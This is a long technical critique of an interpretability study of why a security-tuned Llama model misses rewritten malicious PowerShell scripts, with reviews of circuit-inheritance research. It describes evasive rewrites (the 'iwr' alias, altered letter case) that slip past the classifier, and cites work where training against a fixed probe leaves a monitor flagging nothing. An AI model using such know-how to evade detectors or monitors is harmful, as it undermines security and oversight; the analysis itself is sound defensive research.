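Attributing the fall to the MLPs of the first thirteen layers is also a broad explanation. If the main heads hold steady while the total before layer 13 falls, the fall has to come from the token embedding, other heads or the MLPs, and the MLPs are by far the largest of these. The finding narrows the search, but it is still far from identifying a mechanism that someone could repair.

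A method from *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) could test the claim more directly. Laubrock compared open models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, on questions such as whether a human or an AI wrote a given German text. In some experiments, he replaced only the MLPs, or only the attention blocks, in the early layers of one version with those of the other. Someone could make the same swaps between Foundation-Sec and Llama-Instruct, since both descend from Llama-3.1-8B.

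Fetterman's account would be much stronger if Foundation-Sec caught the `iwr` variants after receiving Llama-Instruct's first thirteen MLPs but still missed them after receiving Llama-Instruct's attention blocks. A hybrid might also just work badly, so Laubrock checked how well each one still predicted ordinary text.

### Why token splitting is not enough

Changing a command name's capitals can affect a model before any head or MLP runs, because it can change how the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the name. A tokeniser tends to keep common words in a few large pieces, but it may break an oddly capitalised name into smaller and rarer ones. Foundation-Sec and Llama-Instruct use the same tokeniser, so both received identical sequences of tokens, and the splitting alone can't explain why only one of them failed.

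It could still be the trigger, if one model handles unusual tokens less well. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025) tested how well models handle them by splitting ordinary text into valid but unusual tokens. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, Llama-Instruct kept 87.7% of its normal performance with random splits and 79.4% when every character was its own token. Splitting text into single characters raised its score from 68.6% to 82.9% on one task, which was to choose the right description of a piece of code.

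Zheng and colleagues traced the tolerance to instruction training. Base models given a prompt as single characters produced garbled text, while versions with supervised fine-tuning replied fluently. Cisco and Meta trained their assistants separately, and Weerawardhena and colleagues relied heavily on their own synthetic data, so Foundation-Sec may have less of this tolerance. That would be a loss of general robustness, which could happen without any change in how the model interprets a command's name.

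Poor tolerance for odd tokens is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A model with that weakness should also have trouble with `Invoke-WebRequest` in unusual case, but Foundation-Sec handles that and fails on `iwr`, which contains no odd capitals.

Fetterman also concludes that the difference must lie in how the MLPs transform the token embeddings, but the shared tokeniser doesn't establish that. It gives a token the same number in both models, but each model has its own vector for that number and its own attention weights, and Cisco's training could have changed either.

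### A better prompt moves the problem

Under the standard prompt, Foundation-Sec missed all four `iwr` variants. Fetterman then tried a prompt that told the model to classify "based on overall purpose, not individual constructs". It caught all four, but it began to miss scripts that it had caught before:

| Variants | Missed with standard prompt | Missed with purpose prompt |
|---|---|---|
| `iwr` alias | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
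| `Invoke-Expression`, alternating case | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| `Invoke-Expression`, small letters | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| `DownloadString`, small letters | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| `DownloadString`, alternating case | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Other case changes, leaving out `IEX` | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Misses rose from 5 to 12 among the 43 case changes and from 9 to 12 across all 47 variants in the table. The prompt therefore caused more misses than it fixed, even without counting the further misses Fetterman saw on other disguised forms of `Invoke-Expression`. Llama-Instruct missed nothing with either prompt.

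A team might run both prompts and block a script if either one flags it. That would catch the `iwr` variants and most of the others in the table. It would still let through at least five: the four in alternating case, which Foundation-Sec misses with both prompts, and one in lowercase.

The changes also run in opposite directions. Making Foundation-Sec more suspicious overall should not have increased misses on any rewrite, and making it less suspicious should not have removed the `iwr` misses. A change in general suspicion therefore can't explain both results, so the prompt must have changed how much weight the model gives to different wordings. This is some of the better evidence that Foundation-Sec's trouble is tied to particular commands.

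### Does Llama-Instruct simply call more scripts malicious?

None of this explains why Llama-Instruct missed no malicious scripts. A classifier that labels every script malicious would also miss none, however the scripts were reworded. Llama-Instruct is far from that extreme, but all seven of its errors on the 74 matched pairs were false alarms, and Foundation-Sec's whole gain in accuracy comes from avoiding them.

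Llama-Instruct's larger margins could also protect it. The average malicious margin is 8.15 in Llama-Instruct and 3.75 in Foundation-Sec. Suppose a rewrite lowers both by 5. Llama-Instruct would still block the average script, with a margin of 3.15, but Foundation-Sec would let it through, with a margin of −1.25. The benchmark would record a miss only for Foundation-Sec, even though both models were equally sensitive to the rewrite.

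Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates the two things that this example confuses. A judge's sensitivity is how well it tells the two kinds of case apart, and its criterion is how much evidence it demands before it gives one answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied the theory to language models that decide whether to act, for instance by calling a tool. Two of their models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time. The formulas are

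d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ is sensitivity and c the criterion. For the PowerShell models, H is the share of malicious scripts that the model flags, F is the share of benign scripts that it flags, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A negative c means that the model leans towards "malicious".

Since z is infinite at 0% and 100%, a common correction adds half a case to each count and one to each total. For the 74 pairs, this gives Llama-Instruct a d′ of 3.76 and a c of −0.60, and Foundation-Sec a d′ of 4.95 and a c of 0. So Llama-Instruct leans towards "malicious", and Foundation-Sec seems more sensitive on ordinary scripts.

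The second half of that is shaky. With 74 pairs, a perfect score always produces 4.95 and 0, wherever the model's threshold falls between the scores of its malicious and benign scripts. Llama-Instruct might also reach a perfect score with a stricter threshold. Its malicious scripts average 8.15, and if all of them score higher than the seven benign scripts it flagged, a stricter threshold would remove every false alarm without causing a miss. In that case, security training would have improved accuracy only by moving the threshold.

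The lean toward calling scripts malicious seems to predate Llama 3.1. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, caught practically every malicious script but also raised many false alarms, and so did two other general models of similar size that Fetterman tested.

However, changing the prompt can increase misses even when the weights stay the same. When Fetterman added the two most similar scripts from a labelled collection to Llama 3's prompt, false alarms fell from about 140 to about 14 in 500 benign scripts, and misses rose from practically none to about 55 in 500 malicious ones. Overall accuracy rose to 93%, but a test on malicious scripts alone would have made the model look worse.

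The script families in which Foundation-Sec's misses occurred also fit the threshold explanation better than Fetterman acknowledges. The patching results suggest that many `Invoke-Expression` and `Invoke-WebRequest` scripts start close to the threshold. The two misses on indirect `DownloadString` calls both came from seeds linked to `FromBase64String`, another family in which small falls changed many verdicts. These three families account for 15 of the 19 misses. Foundation-Sec missed no `DownloadFile` scripts, which mostly start far from the threshold.

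A low starting margin can't fully explain the misses, because the classifier still detects `Invoke-WebRequest` scripts after a change of case but misses them when the alias is used. The two rewrites must also remove different amounts of evidence, but the benchmark doesn't record how much each removes.

The comparison of margins is also weak because one unit may not mean the same in both models. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. An ideal judge would raise its log-odds, which correspond to the logit margin here, by 2.77 when the share went from 20% to 80%. Base models moved by less than that and most post-trained models by more. Llama-Instruct's margins might likewise be larger because it produces bigger numbers for the same evidence, and then a rewrite would also reduce them by more units.

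### What the reversal evidence answers

The internal evidence rules out one version of the threshold explanation, in which the rewrites only slightly reduce the malicious signal inside Foundation-Sec. In that case, the layer-12 heads should weaken and the MLPs should behave much as before. Fetterman instead found active heads and a large change in the MLPs. A threshold that is the same for the seed and the variant can't cause that, so something in Foundation-Sec responds to the spelling.

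But the threshold explanation can still be right if Foundation-Sec responds to spelling, provided Llama-Instruct responds as much and has more margin to spare. Fetterman's main evidence against this is that the signal before layer 13 turns negative in Foundation-Sec and stays positive in Llama-Instruct. Equal drops could produce that difference, since a signal that falls by 4 changes sign if it starts at 1 but not if it starts at 7. Showing that Llama-Instruct is less sensitive to the rewrite would require comparing the size of the change from seed to variant in both models. Fetterman's sign test is less open to this objection because it neutralises a command's name in both models and compares how far the margins move, not where they end up.

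Rewriting benign scripts in the same ways would reveal much more. These invented averages show three things that could be happening in Foundation-Sec, all of which would produce misses on the present benchmark:

| Invented average margins | Malicious scripts | Benign scripts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 3 | −5 | 8 |
| Rewritten: all scripts shift | −1 | −9 | 8 |
| Rewritten: evidence lost | −1 | −5 | 4 |
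| Rewritten: evidence reversed | −3 | −1 | −2 |

If all scripts shift together, the model still separates the two kinds, and moving the threshold fixes the errors. If evidence is lost, moving the threshold catches more malicious scripts only by adding false alarms. In the last case no threshold helps, because malicious scripts now look more benign to the model than benign ones do. Only this last case is strictly a reversal. Laubrock points out that a general bias moves every text alike, so it can't put the two groups in the wrong order.

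Laubrock found such reversals on newspaper articles. He measured sensitivity from the order of the scores alone, without a threshold, so zero means chance and a negative number means the order is reversed. The base version of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored −0.36, and its post-trained version scored −1.01. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the same articles well, so the models had the relevant information but their answers used it the wrong way round. Fetterman believes the same happens with the rewritten scripts. The PowerShell benchmark can't yet show this because it has no benign variants to rank.

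Research on vulnerable code gives a practical reason to include rewritten harmless commands in the test. *LLMxCPG* (2025) tests a detector of security flaws on code rewritten without a change in meaning, for example by renaming a function's parameters. On one dataset, the detector's recall rose and its precision fell because it flagged more of both the flawed and the sound code. A test on flawed code alone would have shown only the improvement in recall. If unusual wording also makes Llama-Instruct more suspicious, it could catch every rewritten attack but also flag every harmless command that uses `iwr`.

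The other remedy is to compare the models at matched thresholds. *SkillScreen* (2026) does this for detectors of malicious agent skills. On one test set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 72.1% of malicious skills at its default threshold and flagged only 0.7% of harmless ones. With the threshold set to catch 99% of malicious skills, it flagged 91.1% of harmless ones. Part of that increase arises because a model that answers in words gives only coarse probabilities, so there are few distinct thresholds to choose from. The PowerShell models have a continuous logit margin, so this problem hardly affects them.

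One could test the threshold explanation on the 153 variants by raising Llama-Instruct's threshold until it flags no more benign scripts than Foundation-Sec does, using the same prompt for both, and then counting its misses again. If it still missed none, the threshold explanation would fail. If it began to miss the same `iwr` and `Invoke-Expression` variants, much of the contrast between the models would disappear. The calculation requires only the margins for scripts that both models have already classified, but a reliable result would need more than 74 benign scripts. With so few, the one or two that Llama-Instruct scores as most suspicious would determine the new threshold.

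## Predicting the failures from ordinary scripts

A team about to deploy a classifier usually has plenty of ordinary scripts and few rewritten ones. Fetterman proposes two checks that compare the fine-tuned model with its base on ordinary, or canonical, scripts. They aim to show which command families to search for evasive rewrites. The first measures how far the model's internal evidence has drifted. The second neutralises a command's name and records which way the verdict moves.

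### A probe for drift

A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's activations in order to predict some property. Fetterman's probe has the form

prediction = w · x + b

where x is the residual stream just before layer 13, and w and b are the fitted numbers. It predicts how far each of the four main layer-12 heads pushes towards "malicious". Because x has 4,096 entries and there were only 206 scripts, many choices of w would fit the data perfectly. Fetterman therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and scored the probe on scripts left out of the fitting.

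Within Llama-Instruct, the predictions correlated with the heads' actual contributions at 0.80 to 0.87. That is less impressive than it sounds. The heads write to the stream just before the probe reads it, so x already contains their outputs as terms in a sum. Fetterman also used Llama-Instruct's activations to predict two things about Foundation-Sec:

| Predicted from Llama-Instruct's activations | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
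|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each main layer-12 head in Llama-Instruct | 0.80–0.87 | 64–76% |
| Size of the shift in Foundation-Sec's internal state when the command name is neutralised | 0.83 | 69% |
| Change in Foundation-Sec's margin when five layer-12 heads are ablated | 0.41 | 17% |

Fetterman blames the drop to 0.41 on the gap that fine-tuning opened between the models. But the last row differs from the first in both the model and the quantity predicted. The middle row also predicts from one model to the other, and its correlation stays high, so the drop may come mostly from the change in quantity. An ablation's effect depends on whether other components compensate, which makes it harder to predict from an activation than a head's own output is. Predicting Llama-Instruct's ablation effects from its own activations would show which change is responsible. If that correlation were also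 about 0.4, fine-tuning would have little to do with the drop.

A probe that explains 17% of the variation predicts single scripts poorly, so Fetterman ranks command families instead. Averaging divides random error by the square root of the number of scripts, or about 4.4 for the 19 `Invoke-WebRequest` pairs and 2.6 for the seven `-EncodedCommand` pairs. To measure drift, a team would run both models on the same scripts, apply the same probe to each, and compare the family averages.

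Averaging does not remove an error that affects a whole family in the same direction. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a model trained against a fixed probe. The activations for harmful and harmless text shifted together until the probe flagged nothing, although a fresh probe could still have separated them. A family's average could shift in the same way between Llama-Instruct and Foundation-Sec, with no loss of evidence.

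Drift doesn't always cause failure. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect unsafe prompts and applied them unchanged to eight successors. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on the main test set (the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one) changed by at most 0.027. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy.

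A frozen probe can still track a real failure if it is applied at the right token. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fitted probes for harmful requests on eight chat models and applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions, many of which complied with requests that the original models refused. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as they had in the original models when applied at the last token of the request. At the last token before the answer, however, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in versions where refusal had weakened, compared with 87% where it had not. Across all versions, the rank correlation between the remaining separation and the rise in compliance was −0.87.

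The probes could rank different fine-tunes of one model, but their readings were not comparable between models. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B with weakened refusal kept 57–76% of the separation, while some Gemma versions kept only 42–50% with little change in behaviour. As a control, Cao and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether a request was long or short. It lost separation at the same position in every fine-tune, so some drift there is normal and only drift beyond that is evidence about refusal. Fetterman reports no comparable control. The study also gives no drift scores for the seven command families, so they can't be ranked by drift and compared with the misses.

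### Drivers and suppressors

The sign test does have a result. For each malicious script, Fetterman replaces the embeddings of the command's name with the average embedding of the model's whole vocabulary, and measures

change = margin with the name neutralised − original margin

If the margin falls, the name was a driver, since it had been pushing the verdict towards "malicious". If the margin rises, the name was a suppressor. The test flags a family when its name is a driver in the base model and a suppressor in the fine-tuned one.

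Most command names were drivers in both models. The clear exception was `Invoke-WebRequest`. Neutralising it lowered Llama-Instruct's margin by an average of 1.60 and raised Foundation-Sec's by 1.13. Foundation-Sec's margin rose in 14 of the 19 scripts (73.7%). If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 14 rises would occur about 3% of the time. That would be decent evidence if Fetterman had tested only this family, but testing seven makes it more likely that one would show such a result by chance.

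The size of the change would predict failures in a different family, `DownloadFile`. Neutralising that command lowered Llama-Instruct's margin by 8.0, close to its average margin on malicious scripts, and Foundation-Sec's by less than 5.5. The gap between the models is therefore at least 2.5, and probably more than the 2.73 for `Invoke-WebRequest`, because Fetterman describes the other families' changes as small. But neither model missed a rewritten `DownloadFile` script. Llama-Instruct can evidently rely heavily on a command's name and still recognise the script when the name looks different.

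The two models share a common ancestor, and the name may also have been a suppressor there already. If so, Meta's training reversed its role and Cisco's did not.

### Why the alias still causes a miss

If the name `Invoke-WebRequest` makes Foundation-Sec less likely to label a script malicious, replacing it with the alias `iwr` should improve detection. But Foundation-Sec missed all four variants that used the alias.

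According to Fetterman, the full name has two effects on an ordinary script. It acts as a suppressor, so removing it raises the margin a little. But Foundation-Sec's output also appears to depend on the script's web addresses, arguments and payload structure, which the model processes in relation to the command. When `iwr` replaces the full name, the MLPs before layer 13 lose or invert that evidence, which lowers the margin by more than removing the suppressor raises it.

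Suppose a script starts with a margin of 2. Replacing the name with the neutral embedding would raise the margin to 3.13, based on the average effect. Substituting the alias `iwr` takes it below zero. So the alias must leave the margin more than 3.13 lower than the neutral embedding does, although both remove the same name.

This is hard to reconcile with the second part of the answer. If the surrounding evidence depended on the command, the neutral embedding should have destroyed that evidence too, because an average over the whole vocabulary identifies no command. Instead the margin rose, so `iwr` itself must do damage that a meaningless vector does not. Perhaps Foundation-Sec has learned to associate the alias with harmless scripts.

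The explanation may also lie in individual scripts that the average obscures. In five of the 19 scripts, neutralising the name did not raise the margin, and Fetterman doesn't say how the four scripts behind the `iwr` variants behaved. If all four were among those five, there would be no puzzle, but the sign test would have identified the right family for the wrong reason. Alternatively, the name may not be a suppressor, and the neutral embedding, which never occurs in real text, may itself raise the margin because Foundation-Sec processes it like obfuscation.

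Fetterman measured the suppressor effect on ordinary scripts and the MLPs' push towards "benign" on the `iwr` variants. The claim connecting the two, that evidence anchored to the command goes missing, is an interpretation. Neutralising `iwr` in the four missed variants would test it directly. If Foundation-Sec then detected them, the alias itself would be the problem. If it still missed them, the anchor explanation would be much more plausible. Replacing the command with an invented name would also show how the model treats a command it has no associations with.

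### Whether this is an indicator rule

Fetterman concludes that specialisation can turn inherited structure into "brittle indicator rules". Under such a rule, a model would treat a script as probably malicious because it contains a certain command, and rewriting the command would remove the evidence the rule relies on. Foundation-Sec may treat `Invoke-Expression` as this kind of indicator. The command's name isn't among the exceptions in the sign test, and the model missed every variant that assembled the name at run time.

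`Invoke-WebRequest` doesn't fit this pattern. Foundation-Sec treats its name, if anything, as evidence that a script is harmless. Llama-Instruct treats the name as a sign of malice, and it caught all the aliases. Judging a script by its addresses and arguments is also roughly what a good analyst does. Foundation-Sec's failure does depend on spelling, but it is better described as context reading that breaks when the command is spelled differently than as a rule about an indicator. The result is also evidence against the idea that attack reports taught Foundation-Sec to treat every command name in them as malicious.

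The difference affects the remedy. If a classifier relies too much on a name, its developers can add harmless scripts that contain the name, which makes the name alone a weaker sign of malice. That would not help much if the classifier already leans towards "benign" when it sees `Invoke-WebRequest`. Training on malicious scripts that use `iwr` would be the more obvious fix.

### How well the sign test did

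The test flagged one family out of seven, and that family accounts for four of Foundation-Sec's 19 misses. The table compares its choice with a cruder measure from the patching experiment, the share of verdicts that changed when the main route carried benign activations:

| Family | Flagged by the sign test | Verdicts changed by patching | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Invoke-Expression` | No | 50% | 9 |
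| `Invoke-WebRequest` | Yes | 47% | 4 |
| `DownloadString` | No | 44% | 0 |
| `FromBase64String` | No | 37% | 2 |
| `IEX` | No | 32% | 4 |
| `DownloadFile` | No | 20% | 0 |
| `-EncodedCommand` | No | 0% | 0 |

The two misses in the `FromBase64String` row came from rewritten `DownloadString` calls in scripts of that family. Four of the seven families had at least one miss, so a family chosen at random had a 57% chance of being one of them. One correct flag is therefore weak evidence that the test works. The test also did not flag `Invoke-Expression` or its alias `IEX`, which together produced 13 misses. A team that focused on the flagged family would have found the `iwr` problem but not this larger one.

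The top two families in the patching column also account for 13 misses. We already know where the misses are, so this ranking's success proves little, but it does provide a baseline for the sign test. Another baseline, which takes even less computation, would be the average margin of each family's ordinary scripts, since scripts near the threshold may be the easiest to push over it.

Fetterman presents the output as a list of priorities and acknowledges that the benchmark also found misses elsewhere. Cisco's post says that the method predicts nothing about single scripts. Even as a list of priorities, the output lacks detail, because the test identifies the family but not which rewrite causes misses, and in this family only the alias did. The result may also depend on the prompt, as the misses did, so a team should at least run the test with the prompt it plans to deploy.

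The sign test uses an ablation on ordinary scripts to predict behaviour on unusual ones, and there is a deeper reason for caution about this kind of inference. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules equally well, one that counts the brackets and one that checks whether they nest properly. Every model was therefore at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings, and only unusual strings showed which rule a model had learned. Flattening the attention patterns reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by an average of 0.6%, but changed accuracy a great deal on unusual ones. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24.

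The same experiment gives some reason to hope that the sign test works. Models with heads that tracked nesting on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on unusual ones. In some of them, however, disabling the attention patterns made the model follow the rule *more* closely, so the heads predicted rule-following even though they weakened it. By analogy, a change of sign could be a useful warning even if Fetterman's account of the mechanism is wrong. But Li and colleagues needed a large population of models to show that their indicator was reliable, and Fetterman has only one pair.

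### Other ways to compare two models

Some methods measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a particular answer. In *TuCo* (2025), Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques pass the tuned model's internal state through each layer twice, once with the base model's weights and once with the tuned weights. The base layer's output is the pretraining part, and the difference between the outputs is the fine-tuning part. Adding up each part over all layers gives

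TuCo = |fine-tuning part| ÷ (|pretraining part| + |fine-tuning part|)

where the bars denote the size of a vector. On chat models with safety training, the value tended to be lower for prompts that got past the training. Across six models, the AUC for picking out those prompts ranged from 0.51, which is no better than chance, to 0.94. The 0.51 came from a model that almost never failed. Nuti and colleagues stress that TuCo is a tool for analysis and not a detector. It would also look for the wrong thing in the PowerShell case, where the suspected problem is that fine-tuning contributes too much of the wrong signal.

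Other methods measure drift during training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor by Nghiem and colleagues that tracks movement along directions associated with character traits. They built it using four kinds of fine-tuning data, and it distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly on three other kinds. That is much better validation than a single pair allows. But the monitor detected significant drift at about the same time as the model's answers became measurably misaligned, so it gave little advance warning.

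Open-ended comparisons of two models can find the wrong difference. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the models' output scores to find tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely, which suits a chatbot better than a classifier with two possible answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two other methods on a model fine-tuned to assume that its user was female. Both missed the assumption and instead reported that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was true but irrelevant. A ranking of command families by drift could likewise put harmless changes at the top.

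Prediction works better when researchers can examine the altered input itself. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of a single model's answers on five tasks would be wrong after changes such as rephrasing, typos or translation. Their best method checks whether the internal values that normally produce a correct answer still do so when moved into other prompts. It came first in eight of ten altered settings. An ordinary probe on the prompt's last token did badly by comparison. On a task that asks for the right name in a sentence, its AUC fell from 0.82 on ordinary prompts to 0.44 on rephrased ones, which is worse than guessing. To predict failures on PowerShell, the method would need the rewritten scripts that Fetterman hopes to do without.

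### What a fair test would need

Most of the weaknesses in the evidence come from having only one pair of models and one flagged family. Twenty fine-tuned classifiers with seven families each would give 140 predictions to score. Fetterman would have to commit to the predictions before generating any rewrites, apply the same number and kinds of rewrites to every family, and include the families that the test classifies as safe. Each classifier would need its true base model for comparison. The test should then predict failures better than the ranking based on ordinary margins, since that ranking requires no base model or ablation.

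The sign test would also have to save work compared with testing rewrites directly. *Alteron* (2026) does such direct testing for text classifiers in general, by transforming a fixed set of inputs, running successive versions of a classifier on them and reporting where a new version has become less stable. In 81 comparisons it flagged 16 regressions that the usual benchmark scores did not reflect. For PowerShell, running an eight-billion-parameter model on a few hundred short scripts takes little compute, and a program can substitute aliases and change letter case automatically. The sign test would save the most effort on rewrites that someone has to check by hand, such as commands assembled at run time, but these include the `Invoke-Expression` variants that it failed to predict.

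## Entity tracking, name identification and arithmetic: does the circuit survive?

Fetterman's evidence for inheritance comes from one pair of models and one task. Other researchers have tested for inheritance in tasks that are easier to control: remembering which object is in which box, working out who received a gift, and doing sums. In each case, the fine-tuned models kept most of the attention heads and other components that their base models used. Researchers disagree about whether the result is still the same circuit, and much of the disagreement arises because they count different things.

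### Seventy-two heads in four models

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes (e.g. "The apple is in Box F") and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". The model should continue with "apple". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

Prakash and colleagues compared Meta's original Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, and Goat-7B was fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA. FLoat-7B had the same arithmetic training as Goat-7B, except that every weight could change. Arithmetic training raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%, even though the training data contained no boxes.

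To find Llama-7B's circuit, the researchers used path patching to work backwards from the answer, looking first for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those, and so on. They then removed the heads that added less than 1% to the circuit's performance. This left 72 heads, counting a head twice if it works at two positions in the text. Five of the 72 read the structure of a phrase, 20 detect the position of the right object in the list, seven pass it on to the end of the prompt, and 40 use that position to fetch the object's name.

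The circuit finds an object mainly by its place in the list, not by the letter of its box. Prakash and colleagues showed this by patching between prompts with different boxes and objects. Suppose the answer is third in the first prompt's list and first in the second's. Copying the position heads' outputs from the first prompt into the second pushes the model towards the third object in the second list, which is not the correct answer to either prompt.

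They then ran the same 72 heads in all four models, replacing the output of every other head with its average and leaving the MLPs alone:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

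Random sets with the same number of heads scored between 0% and 1%. The old heads also scored higher inside the arithmetic models than the whole Llama-7B model did, so training had improved what passes through them. The remaining nine or ten points must come from other heads.

Separate searches in the two arithmetic models each found a circuit of 175 heads. In both models, 54 of the original 72 heads reappeared in the same group. If each group were drawn at random from the model's 1,024 heads, only about four would. The overlap exceeds chance by far more than Rojas Nunez and colleagues found after supervised training on science questions.

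The growth from 72 heads to 175 is less informative, because it comes partly from larger starting sets. Path patching ranks heads by their effect but doesn't set a cutoff. Prakash and colleagues started with the top 90 heads in Llama-7B and the top 200 in the arithmetic models, and pruning removed only 18 and 25 of them, respectively.

They nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning inserted additional components. But one of their own results suggests that at least some of the heads that look new in Goat may already have helped with the task in Llama-7B, where the search was too small to include them. Goat's 175 heads, run alone in Llama-7B, scored 77%, compared with 66% for Llama's own circuit.

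### What had improved

Prakash and colleagues used cross-model activation patching to find out why the arithmetic models did better. They ran Goat on a prompt, saved the outputs of one group of heads, and substituted them for the outputs of the same heads in Llama-7B on the same prompt.

If Llama's accuracy rises, the improvement passes through those outputs. The method also tests whether Goat encodes the information in a form that Llama's later layers can use, which a list of shared heads can't show.

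Replacing the outputs of the Llama-7B heads that fetch the object's name with those from the arithmetic-tuned models raised Llama-7B to the tuned models' full accuracy. Doing the same for the heads that pass on the object's position also produced a large gain. This is better evidence of inheritance than circuit overlap, because it shows that the heads still pass information in the same form after tuning.

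The gain from the name-fetching heads is weaker evidence about where the improvement began, because these heads come last in the circuit and their outputs already reflect anything that earlier heads and MLPs do better. The gain from the position heads suggests that at least part of the improvement starts earlier. Moving the heads' weights between models, as Gupta and colleagues did in their study of hints, would help show whether a head itself improved or just receives better information.

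### Stronger heads, including those that oppose the answer

The arithmetic models improved at tracking boxes as a side effect. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) instead trained GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, on the same task whose circuit they examined. The task was indirect object identification. Given "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the model should answer "Rebecca".

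Earlier research had mapped this circuit. Some heads detect that one name occurs twice, and others steer attention away from the repeated name. "Name movers" then copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also contains "negative name movers", which make the correct name less likely, and backup heads that take over if the main name movers fail.

Before fine-tuning, the logit for the correct name exceeded the logit for the other name by an average of 3.55. The margin grew to 11.56 after three passes through the training data and 26.83 after 100. Chhabra and colleagues found that existing heads performed the same functions more strongly and that some new heads began performing them too, but they found no new kind of mechanism. One backup head, L10H10, became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

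The circuit grew by about 40% between the first pass and the hundredth, but by the end the original components could produce nearly the whole margin without the new heads. Chhabra and colleagues ran only the original circuit's components in the tuned model and compared the margin with that of the enlarged circuit. The two differed by 2.2 out of 11.5 after three passes and by 0.41 out of 26.65 after 100.

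Training also strengthened the negative name movers, even over 100 passes. It would be surprising for a circuit built from nothing for this task to include heads that lower the correct answer's score. Their survival suggests that training amplified an existing circuit, including its counterproductive parts. Other research has linked such heads to a model's ability to compensate for damage, so they may also be useful in ways that the margin doesn't measure.

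But an inherited circuit can end up doing the opposite of what it did before. In another experiment, Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 on wrong answers, such as Mark giving flowers to Mark. After five passes, the average margin had gone from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now copied the repeated name, and the negative name movers suppressed it instead of the right one. A list of the circuit's heads would look much the same before and after training, although the answer had reversed. Fetterman's claim that training changed what a command's name means to the model is therefore compatible with inheritance, but inheritance isn't evidence for it.

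A third training set replaced the right answer with a random name that was not in the prompt. After three passes, on an example where "Mary" was correct, the model still ranked "Mary" first with a logit of 21.70, but "Elizabeth", which was not in the prompt, scored 21.40. An accuracy test would mark this answer correct, even though the name movers could no longer copy the right name.

Retraining on correct examples restored the original heads to their roles. Chhabra and colleagues found the same pattern of amplification, corruption and recovery in GPT-2's circuit for the "greater-than" task, in which the model must complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Both tasks are simple and the model is small, so these results show that fine-tuning can change a circuit in this way, but not how often it does.

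### Arithmetic that the base model did badly

Wang and colleagues object to the choice of tasks in this earlier work. GPT-2 gets about 98% of the name problems right before any tuning, so there is little error left for training to reduce by building anything new. Other studies, including the one on boxes, tuned their models on general data rather than the task itself. Wang and colleagues argue that under those conditions, researchers will mostly see existing mechanisms get stronger. The objection is fair for the name study but applies less well to the box study, where Llama-7B was wrong a third of the time and the models tuned on arithmetic halved that error rate.

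Their own tasks left much more to learn. Before training, Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, solved 18% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300 and 16% of number sequences. Full fine-tuning raised these scores to 79% and 92%. The researchers extracted a circuit at each of a series of checkpoints and calculated

change rate = average number of parts that changed between checkpoints ÷ number of parts in the first circuit

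where the parts are either components or connections. As noted earlier, the rate for connections was two to three times the rate for components, and Wang and colleagues describe the result as a new circuit. They found the same pattern with full fine-tuning, with LoRA and two other economical training methods, and in two larger models.

Part of this difference follows from how they built the circuits. They scored every connection and kept the top 5%. In a model of this size that leaves at least 4,000 connections among about 400 heads and MLPs. A component normally stays in such a circuit for as long as it keeps one of its connections, so many connections can change while the list of components stays the same. In an extreme, invented case, heads A and B feed heads C and D:

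| | Connections | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | A to C, B to D | A, B, C, D |
| After tuning | A to D, B to C | A, B, C, D |
| Share kept | 0% | 100% |

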